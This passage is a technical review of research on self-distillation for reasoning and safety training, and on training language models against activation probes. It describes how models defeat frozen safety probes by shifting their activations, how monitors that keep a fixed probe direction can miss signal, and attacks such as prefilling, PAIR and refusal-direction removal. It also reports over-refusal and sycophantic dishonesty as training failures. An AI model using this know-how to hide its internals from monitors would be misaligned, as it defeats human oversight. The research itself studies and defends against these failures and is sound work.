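*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that matching the teacher more closely made the student worse, although it should help if the student learns from the solution. He, Li and colleagues kept the teacher and the student in direct mode, so the solution was the only difference between them at the start of training. Minimising the loss above brought Qwen3-1.7B closer to its teacher, reducing the divergence from about 0.064 to 0.045. But its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts also fell, from 43.3% to 30.0%. The two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, declined in a similar way.

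Yet the published version of OPSD does raise scores. He et al. attribute this to OPSD's cap on each token's contribution to the loss, $q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which is set at a small threshold to stop single tokens from dominating. A capped term is constant, so it has no gradient. The terms that exceed such a small cap are those of tokens the teacher prefers, which the loss was supposed to make more likely.

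Suppose the student gives "wait" 60% and "so" 40%, while the teacher gives "wait" 40% and "so" 60%. The term for "so" is $0.6\ln 1.5 \approx 0.24$, far above the cap of $10^{-7}$ that He and colleagues use, so it drops out of the gradient. They prove that the remaining gradient is the same as for an uncapped loss with a different target. Let $C$ be the set of capped tokens and $Q_C$ their total probability under the teacher. The new target is

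$$r(v) = \begin{cases} Q_C\,p(v) & v \in C \\ q(v) + Q_C\,p(v) & v \notin C \end{cases}$$

For "wait", this gives $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.76$. The student assigns it 60% and the teacher 40%, but the update pulls the student towards 76%. Zhang and colleagues use a much higher cap of 0.05, which would still reverse the update in this example but not when the disagreement is smaller.

With the very low cap, both accuracy and divergence from the teacher rose during training. Qwen3-8B went from 26.3% to 49.6% accuracy while its answers grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens. He and colleagues then reversed the direction on purpose, using a target proportional to $p(v)\left(p(v)/q(v)\right)^n$. With $n = 0.1$, the three models' accuracy peaked at 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3%. With $n = 1$, the answers kept growing until they all reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens before finishing, and accuracy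 dropped to zero.

With $n = 1$, models trained to move away from a teacher that saw the solution to a randomly chosen other problem reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% before their answers grew too long. These peaks were higher than those with relevant solutions at the same setting. Relevant and irrelevant solutions had almost the same effect on the teacher. Of the tokens whose probability both kinds of solution changed noticeably, over 91% moved in the same direction, and the words most affected included "maybe", "however", "wait" and "check". Seeing any solution apparently makes the teacher express less hesitation, so the student hesitates less when trained to imitate it and more when trained to move away from it.

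This is good evidence that the gains don't require the content of the solution, although it comes from one training seed, one model family and, for most comparisons, 30 problems. It doesn't show that moving away from a teacher creates a new ability. Adhinarta and colleagues measured 75.6% on the same competition for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode without this additional training, slightly above the best score He and colleagues reached by training it in direct mode. The reversal may mostly lead the model to use, in direct mode, reasoning it had learned in earlier training.

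Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement either. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, moving away from it lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the limit but raised its accuracy only from 14.8% to 16.3%. That teacher mainly changed the probability of stopping. To test whether the penalty on words of reconsideration matters, Zhang and colleagues also removed the loss wherever a student wrote one. The students used such words about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve. So the suppressed words may be a symptom of a broader change in style.

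### Gains on familiar problems

SDPO's results raise a different doubt. The method's inventors reported a 7.6% gain over GRPO on a set of programming problems, but they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead split the problems in half and trained three models for 200 steps.

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 18.4 points on held-back test cases for the problems the model had practised. But it lowered accuracy on new problems in all three models, by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.5 for Qwen3-14B and 9.9 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised accuracy on new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points respectively. The students trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem, which suggests that they had partly memorised solutions.

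Training on one science subject with SDPO improved that subject about as much as reinforcement learning did, but average accuracy in the other areas fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points, depending on the subject. Reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Training on the use of software tools with SDPO was an exception and raised accuracy elsewhere by 0.9 points. A model that had learned to reason better from its teacher's feedback should not lose this much accuracy in other areas.

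Adhinarta and colleagues also compared training gradients on Qwen3-8B with the direction that raises rewards on new mathematics problems. The cosine was about −0.16 for OPSD and +0.12 for reinforcement learning, so OPSD should lower those rewards at first. The variants with a thinking teacher also had negative cosines, yet they ended with large gains in direct mode. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that conflicting gradients poorly predict accuracy after training.

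### When the text does matter

The case for some transfer is strongest when the text comes from a better model. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher complete solution attempts from a larger Qwen model. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model on text problems and another on problems with images. The larger model had produced both a correct and an incorrect attempt at every training problem, so they could compare the two kinds of attempt on the same problems.

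On text problems, the larger model's correct and incorrect attempts both raised accuracy by 1.95 points. On problems with images, its correct attempts added 3.69 points and its incorrect ones 2.98. The small model's own correct attempts added only about one point on either kind of problem, so which model wrote the reasoning mattered more than whether it ended in the right answer. The gains on image problems were largest where the larger model succeeded and the small one had failed, at 11.8 points with correct attempts and 11.1 with incorrect ones.

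Radevski and colleagues explain this by comparing, token by token, the changes that different attempts would produce in the student. On image problems, the changes from two correct attempts had a cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for a correct and an incorrect attempt. The difference was larger near the end of the student's answer, but the final answer made up only 2.3% of the tokens, and most training answers hit the length limit before reaching it. An attempt at a different problem gave much less similar changes, with a cosine of 0.34, and about a quarter of the loss. On text problems it still gave about half of the loss, which fits the idea that much of the effect there comes from the teacher's prompt and thinking mode.

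Direct fine-tuning on the same attempts gave less consistent results. With images, training on incorrect attempts produced less than half the gain of training on correct ones. With text, correct attempts lowered accuracy by 5.65 points while incorrect ones raised it by 0.56, so mistakes don't always harm fine-tuning more. The incorrect attempts were also probably near misses, since the larger model could solve every problem in the training set.

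Two other results show that the reference's relevance to the problem has some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a polished solution or a list of key points with a text of the same length about another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B trained with a full trace scored two points higher than it did when trained with no reference, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the starting model.

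A short hint can also work better than a full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher either the full solution, averaging 657 tokens, or a hint of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, reframed the problem or stated its category. The table shows each version's best scores, averaged over three competitions.

| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
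|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Reframing of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of the problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the teacher should see the level of detail that the student can still act on. This fits the theory that a student can learn only what it can compute from its own input. But the table has no row for a teacher without a hint, and their teacher also used the thinking template while the student answered directly. A label such as "number theory" contains little of a solution, yet it works about as well as 657 tokens of mathematics, so thinking mode may supply most of the gain in every row.

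### Safety rules in the teacher's prompt

In safety training, the teacher's advantage is access to a safety rule, which contains no answer to copy. The developer also often wants the change in manner that is disappointing in mathematics.

On-policy self-distillation has two forerunners, context distillation and deliberative alignment. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Anthropic researchers used it in 2021 to train the effect of a long prompt of helpful and harmless conversations into a model's weights. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model reasons about a written safety policy in its prompt and is then trained on that reasoning and the resulting answers with the policy removed. A later reinforcement learning stage uses a judge that can read the policy. On-policy self-distillation differs mainly in that the student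 writes answers without seeing the rules and the teacher then corrects them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious version in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*. They put a safety constitution, a written set of principles, into the teacher's prompt and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, as the student. The student became safer but much less helpful. Asked about an image of circus elephants, the original model explained common training methods and warned that they are abusive. The trained model first said it couldn't help, then gave a short, general condemnation.

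Wen and colleagues checked whether the student was copying phrases from the constitution, but the overlap in vocabulary was very low. They found instead that putting the constitution in the teacher's prompt makes the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals, even when an explanation would be safe.

They say their choice of loss makes this worse. They use the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which heavily penalises the student for responses to which the teacher assigns very low probability. Suppose the student explains half the time and refuses half the time, while the teacher explains 1% of the time. The reverse divergence is then 1.61 nats, compared with 0.64 for the forward divergence used in OPSD. If the teacher's probability of explaining falls to 0.01%, the reverse divergence rises to 3.91 and the forward one only to 0.69. The teacher's narrowness causes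 the problem with either loss, but the reverse divergence pushes the student harder towards that narrowness.

Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric model of the collapse, with one direction for safety, one for expressiveness (long and varied answers), and a correlation $\rho$ between them. If $\rho$ is negative, a strong push away from unsafe answers also reduces expressiveness, in proportion to $\rho/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor is −0.67 at $\rho = -0.5$, and the side effect disappears at $\rho = 0$. The model plausibly explains the trade-off, but they assume the two directions and do not measure them in the network's activations.

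Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation, or COPSD, repairs the teacher first. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher learns from a mixture of two kinds of answers:

- For ordinary requests, it learns to give the original model's own answers, so the constitution no longer makes it terse.
- For risky requests, it learns from safe answers by stronger models, which the original model has rewritten in its own style and which match its usual lengths.

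The student then trains on its own answers against this teacher, without seeing the constitution. The first two result columns below show how often judges preferred a model's answers to the original model's, so the original model scores 50% by definition. The last two come from a separate benchmark, VLGuard.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety preferred | Helpfulness preferred | VLGuard safety | Safe requests answered |
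|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| Constitution in the teacher's prompt | 64.5% | 25.0% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| COPSD | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 94.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 50.7% | 95.1% | 51.8% |

COPSD recovers the helpfulness but loses about half of the naive version's safety gain on VLGuard. It also preserves other abilities better than reinforcement learning. On a visual mathematics test, the original model scored 74.8%, COPSD 72.7% and reinforcement learning 57.3%. Removing the original model's own answers from the teacher's training lowered COPSD's score to 64.6%. Training the teacher for five epochs instead of two cut the safety preference to 55.7%.

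COPSD also improved the two other models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B. On InternVL, however, ordinary distillation from a fine-tuned teacher came close to COPSD. Its safety preference was 79.3%, compared with 84.2% for COPSD, and its helpfulness was slightly higher.

### Reducing the safety tax

Safety training often reduces a model's reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that part of this loss comes from training on fixed texts. Their method, OPSA, gives the frozen teacher an instruction that favors refusing when a request is harmful and one that favors helping when it is harmless. To choose the refusal instruction, they tested 30 candidates and picked the one that most often turned the untrained model's unsafe answers into safe ones.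 In a check with three instructions on each of three models, the instructions that did this more often always produced safer students.

Their main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which also uses safe answers that the model itself wrote under a refusal instruction, but fine-tunes on them as fixed texts. Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, OPSA scored on average 4.0 points higher on safety, in a measure that also counts refusals of harmless requests, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the methods compare as follows:

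| Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 1.7% | 51.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 14.8% | 44.3% |
| OPSA | 15.4% | 6.4% | 48.0% |

OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe varies a lot. On Qwen3-8B its safety gain was only 0.3 points, and on Qwen3-1.7B it refused 11.9% of harmless requests, compared with 4.6% for ThinkSafe. Besides training on different text, OPSA matches the teacher's full set of probabilities and uses an instruction chosen by search, and either of these differences could account for some of the gain.

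Fu and colleagues found that the safety teacher disagrees with the original model mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, and on words such as "Sure" and "Here". This would explain why OPSA's best result was against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. These attacks succeeded less often with OPSA than with ThinkSafe in all five models, and never succeeded in two of them. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request based on the model's replies, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five.

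If the safety decision takes only a few tokens, most of the loss may be unnecessary. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of the tokens account for 80% of the disagreement between a safety teacher and its student, and that 71% of those tokens have nothing to do with safety. It also reports that the teacher becomes less able to steer an answer back to safety as the student's unsafe opening gets longer.

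EOPSA addresses both problems. It starts with answers of 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them. It also applies the loss only where the teacher's preferred token marks a turn towards caution, a check for risk or a refusal, such as "check" in place of "make". A language model compiles the list of such changes before training. The loss then covers about 2% of the tokens.

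| Model | Method | Safety | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| | OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| | EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | OPSA | 96.7% | 6.4% | 73.6% |
| | EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original | 45.2% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
| | OPSA | 93.4% | 12.6% | 65.7% |
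| | EOPSA | 96.1% | 14.6% | 66.7% |

Choosing which tokens to train on improved safety more than shortening the answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation with neither change reached 83.5% safety. Adaptive length alone raised this to 86.1%, and token choice alone raised it to 89.2%. Training only on checks for risk, which averaged fewer than one token per two answers, still reached 89.3%. This result is easier to explain if the model could already recognise harmful requests and only had to learn to act on that recognition than if it had to learn what harm is.

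### An account of what the user wants

A habit of caution is not enough when an image and a request each look harmless but are dangerous together, because the model has to notice the connection. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a written account of the user's likely intent in such cases.

Deng and colleagues first tried existing accounts of intent on an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%, and refusals in the first sentence rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. Many of the accounts contained made-up hidden motives or gave the worst interpretation when an innocent one was just as likely. Deng and colleagues therefore wrote new accounts that record the visible evidence, what remains uncertain and which innocent readings are possible, and leave out safety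 labels and instructions to refuse. With the new accounts, the share of safe and helpful answers rose to 41.7%. It was 23.3% when the model was given an account written for a different image and request.

They then trained the student on 1,447 examples, mixed with ordinary examples to protect its general abilities. On two test sets combined, the share of safe and helpful answers rose from 43.9% to 53.5%, and the student received no account of intent when answering. Training took 8 hours, compared with 41 for a method based on reinforcement learning.

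Shuffling the accounts during training lowered success in all five groups of tests, but shuffling the solutions in the mathematics experiments on Qwen3-8B made no difference. The theory of what a student can imitate probably explains the difference. A student can work out much of an account of intent from the image and the request, because the account is based on them, so the loss rewards features that detect the risky combination. A worked solution, by contrast, contains steps that a small model often can't find by itself, and the easiest part of the teacher's behavior to imitate is its confidence.

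### Outputs, not activations

None of the experiments in this section probed the models' activations or intervened on them, so the results provide no direct evidence about whether self-distillation changes a model's representations. He et al., Zhang et al., Radevski et al. and Fu et al. compared token probabilities as well as answers, and Adhinarta et al. compared gradients. Tian et al., Wen et al., Liu et al. and Deng et al. relied on the models' outputs.

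The indirect evidence suggests that training changes different things in different cases. For mathematics, the student seems to connect direct mode to reasoning that it already had. For refusals, it seems to connect an existing sense of harm to a different opening word. Deng and colleagues' shuffled accounts provide the best reason here to expect a new or stronger feature. To test this, researchers could fit a probe for dangerous combinations of image and request separately to the student with matching accounts and the student with shuffled ones. If both probes worked equally well, the training would have changed how the model uses the feature and not how readable it is. The training would then not help a safety monitor, even though it had improved the model's answers.

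## Safety experiments that apply a loss to activations

A developer can also train a model's representations directly, with a loss computed from the activations. A well-known example is representation rerouting, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name "circuit breakers". Their loss pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from where they were and keeps its activations on harmless text in place. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its text tends to break down. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

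More recent methods often use a probe to decide which activations to penalise. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman used a probe penalty to make a language model less sycophantic. But a model can learn to satisfy the probe without behaving any better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares the conditions under which this does and doesn't happen.

### Training against a probe

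The researchers trained two models to be less harmful and one to be more honest. The first two were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its ability to refuse. The third was Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that often contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt puts pressure on it. For harmfulness, the training works like this:

1. Run 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a labelled dataset through the model, and fit a probe to the activations at one layer. The probe gives each token a score $z$, which is positive if the token seems to belong to a harmful answer.
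2. Have the model answer eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and score the tokens in its answers.
3. Adjust a small set of added weights to lower the loss.
4. Either leave the probe frozen or refit it, by running the same labelled answers through the updated model. Then return to step 2.

If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the answers contain $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\left(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\right) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

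The first term is a hinge loss. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, while a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing, so training stops lowering its score. The second term limits damage to the model's other abilities by comparing the trained model's predictions $p_\theta$ with the original model's predictions $p_0$ on a separate set of harmless conversations. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this second term.

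The researchers also tried groups of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activations. A group classifies a token as harmful if any of its probes does. Harmlessness training lasted only 50 updates, or 800 short answers. Honesty training used labelled honest and deceptive answers, covered 16 layers and lasted 30 updates.

### How a model gets past a frozen probe

With frozen probes, the hinge loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a test in which a language model rates harmful answers from 0 to 1, harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe.

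A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful text produces an activation of 2, harmless text produces an activation of −2, and the probe's score is the activation itself. Harmful answers then have a loss of 3. If training shifts every activation down by 3, harmful text moves to −1 and harmless text to −5, and the loss is zero for both. The model can still write the same answers as before, provided its later layers adjust to the shift. The two kinds of text are also still 4 apart, so a new probe would separate them as easily as the old one did.

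The researchers found this pattern in the real activations. The activations for harmful and harmless answers stayed separable as they moved in the same direction, until the harmful ones had crossed the frozen probe's boundary.

Refitting makes the shift useless. In the example, a refitted probe puts its boundary at −3, halfway between the two kinds of text, and gives harmful text a score of 2 again. The model then has three ways left to lower the loss:

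- It can write answers that its own layers represent as harmless.
- It can represent its own harmful answers differently from the labelled ones.
- It can blur the difference between harmful and harmless text until no probe can find it.

The developer wants only the first. A judge who reads the answers can detect the second, and a new probe fitted after training can detect the third.

### Safer answers, often incoherent ones

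Harmfulness fell sharply with refitted probes. For each kind of training, the researchers picked the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on general benchmarks. They tested it on 40 new harmful requests, made either directly or as prefilling attacks, which set the opening words of the model's answer. The table includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer one written answer over another.

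| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, forced opening | Llama, direct | Llama, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO on 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Frozen group of 16 probes | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Refitted group of 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

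The frozen probes are a good matched control for the refitted ones because both use the same labelled data, loss and prompts. Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has ordinary safety training, scored 0.09 on direct requests but 0.59 with a forced opening. A loss on every token of an answer apparently protects better against forced openings than training that mainly affects the first few words.

The researchers also tested an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The models trained with refitted probes also did well against this attack, scoring at most 0.13. This is weaker evidence, because the untrained Llama model was less harmful under this attack than when asked directly (0.34 against 0.76). On Llama, DPO did best, scoring 0.03.

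Despite the low scores, the models trained with refitted probes had a serious drawback. They explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. Some answers reinterpreted the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a hacking program with a placeholder comment where the code should be. Many were broken, especially Mistral's. One reply to a request for fake customer reviews contained only a list of numbers from 1 to 61. Another, to a request for help in driving someone to suicide, called it a wonderful topic and then discussed warning signs and support.

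The loss explains these answers, because a recipe, an empty template and a list of numbers can all have activations on the harmless side of the boundary. The loss is no lower for a clear refusal than for any of them. The KL term protects the model's writing only on harmless conversations. The damage doesn't seem to spread to harmless requests. On 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the trained models refused at most 6%, compared with 1 to 2% before training.

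The researchers also applied a known method for removing a model's refusal directions. It raised the harmfulness of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. A small change is expected in models that hardly ever refuse. Still, because the method intervenes on the finished model, the result shows that the safer behaviour doesn't depend on those directions, although it doesn't show which features it does depend on. The models were less resistant when the researchers fitted each new probe from scratch instead of continuing from the previous one. Removing the refusal directions then raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of four models.

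### More honest answers under pressure

The honesty experiment had fewer side effects. It used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Before training, Qwen3-14B stayed consistent with its beliefs on 47% of the prompts. Training raised this to 63% with a refitted linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear group of 16, and 75% with a linear group. General performance stayed close to its original level.

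One prompt was a request for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model cited whistleblowers and suppressed records that it had made up. After training, it replied that the claim was scientifically unfounded and set out the fossil evidence. The researchers didn't find the broken text or changes of subject that they had seen in the harmfulness experiments. This may be because Qwen could already answer such questions honestly when nobody pressured it, whereas the other two models had little existing tendency to refuse.

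The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its MASK score, and with 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so part of the improvement may be luck. They report no honesty results for frozen probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether refitting was necessary.

### Can a monitor still read the model?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to each model and tested them on held-out labelled answers. The table shows the probes' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

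| New probe fitted to | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Model trained with a refitted linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Model trained with a refitted group of 16 probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The models had therefore not lowered their loss by blurring the distinction. Results were similar on datasets not used in training. Fitting a new probe was important because the probe directions had rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. A monitor that still used the original direction could have missed most of the signal, which is consistent with Barez and colleagues' warning about rotating features.

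The main test uses ready-made answers from a dataset, though, so it shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading. A safety monitor has to recognise harm in what the model itself is writing. The researchers give one example of this, in which a new probe scored the trained Llama's recipe for a "bomb" as mostly harmless but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

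The honesty probes also perform poorly on MASK, and training didn't cause this. A new probe fitted to the original model reached only 0.73, and on the trained models it reached 0.72 and 0.69. A monitor based on these probes would miss many of the lies that MASK tests for, even though training against similar probes made such lies less common.

### A penalty on toxic text

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, on toxic internet comments. They added $\lambda\,p(h)$ to the ordinary language-modelling loss, where $p(h)$ is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigns to the average activation $h$. They hoped the model could learn the information in the comments without becoming more toxic.

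The penalty had little effect. The share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 35% with the penalty, a difference of three answers on 100 test prompts, with one training run. Making the penalty 10, 100 or 1,000 times stronger did not consistently improve the results.

The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while a newly fitted probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of all answers but mostly preserved their order. The frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments failed because of the same kind of shift. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold misses nearly all the answers it should flag.

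In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probes only to label data. The original model wrote five answers to each prompt, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they had a text classifier pick the answers instead. Before training, 23% of answers were toxic.

| What picked the answers | Toxic answers after training | AUROC of new probes |
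|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The classifier had an advantage in the first column because it also measured the results. The second column is more surprising, since the model whose training never involved its activations became the hardest for probes to read. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when probes pick the answers, the model has to keep the features they detect to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. But they warn that the results are noisy and come from a single run. As toxic answers become rare, there are also fewer examples for estimating a probe's accuracy.

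### Probes as rewards

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so that no gradient passes through the probe. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used this approach to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

Their system uses four probes. One finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the system flags a claim, it prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct it. The third probe grades retractions and the fourth grades corrections. All four were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which could search the web. The reward multiplies the grade by ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic.

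During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's reply. The trained model's own activations don't affect the score, so it can raise its reward only by writing different text.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on probes that remain in use after training:

- 35 points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
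- 13 points came from the false claims that these replies fixed.
- 10 points came from the trained weights alone.

Only the last figure measures the lasting effect of a training-only objective. The gain is modest but apparently real, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6) and so hadn't just become more cautious. However, the same Gemini-based procedure labelled the training data and graded the results, so its errors could affect both.

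Using probes to compute the reward is also cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, compared with $3,818 with the probes. They didn't train a model with Gemini as the judge, so it's not clear whether the cheaper reward made the result worse.

The probes still worked after training. In a test with one training seed, Prasad and colleagues used the grading probes to choose the best of 32 possible replies, running them on the activations of either the original model or the trained one. The chosen replies were about equally successful in both cases. This matters because the same probes had supplied the reward during training. The result fits the design, in which changing the trained model's activations to fool the probes would have brought no benefit.

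### A loss on the shape of the activations

An activation loss doesn't need a probe or a labelled property. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim to stop models from refusing harmless requests such as "How can I smash my exam next week?" They blame the repetitive refusals in safety training data, which they think distort the residual stream.

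Researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of safety data and measured how closely one of the main directions in the activations matched the same direction in a model trained without any. As the share of safety data rose from zero to 100%, the match fell from 1.0 to 0.75 and false refusals rose from 63% to 97%. This correlation doesn't show that the change in direction causes the refusals. The rate was already 63% without safety data, so something else must explain most of them.

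Their remedy adds a term computed from the activations in the middle layers. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the amount of variation along the $j$-th main direction, the term is

$$L_{\text{VCL}} = -\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

where $d$ is the total number of directions and $k$ is a small number such as 2 or 4. Llama-3.2-1B's score on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 0.51 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.86 with the extra term. The model also did better on four tests of safety, and its general abilities hardly changed.

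The explanation is less convincing than the scores. The paper's abstract describes the term as a penalty on concentrating variation in a few directions, but the formula rewards concentration. The term is −0.6 if the top directions hold 60% of the variation and −0.8 if they hold 80%. Training lowers the loss, so it should increase concentration, which matches the paper's description where it introduces the formula. Liu and colleagues could test whether concentration matters by training another model with the sign reversed. If that model also refused fewer harmless requests, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as a general regularizing effect.

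### The dispute over training on internals

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls it "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Mowshowitz's argument that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on their tools for analysing how the model reached it. Mowshowitz argues that developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches the model to hide its thinking. Byrnes also quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

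The frozen-probe results support part of this argument, because the models learned to defeat the probe they were trained against. But the models remained readable, since new linear probes fitted to them reached an AUROC of between 0.85 and 0.90, close to the original figures. Wehner and Fritz's comparison also suggests that training only on outputs may not keep a model's internals readable, although a single noisy run can't establish this.

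In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique without recommending it for frontier models. He argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether it is more dangerous to put that pressure on internals than on outputs is an empirical question. He adds that some goals may be much easier to specify through internals, such as ensuring that a model does not behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

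A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the main issue is keeping an independent check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the problem, and the developer has nothing else to examine. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. A model that evades a linear probe might not evade a nonlinear one, or a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations.

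Nanda's post lists as an open question whether one could fit a working probe to a model that had been trained against a frozen probe. The experiments show that this is possible for harmfulness in two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models. He also asked how much harder it is to break a probe when no gradient passes through it. Prasad and colleagues' probes still worked after 360 steps of reinforcement learning, but their method also kept the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gradient. None of the experiments in this section tested whether training against probes breaks other kinds of interpretability tool.

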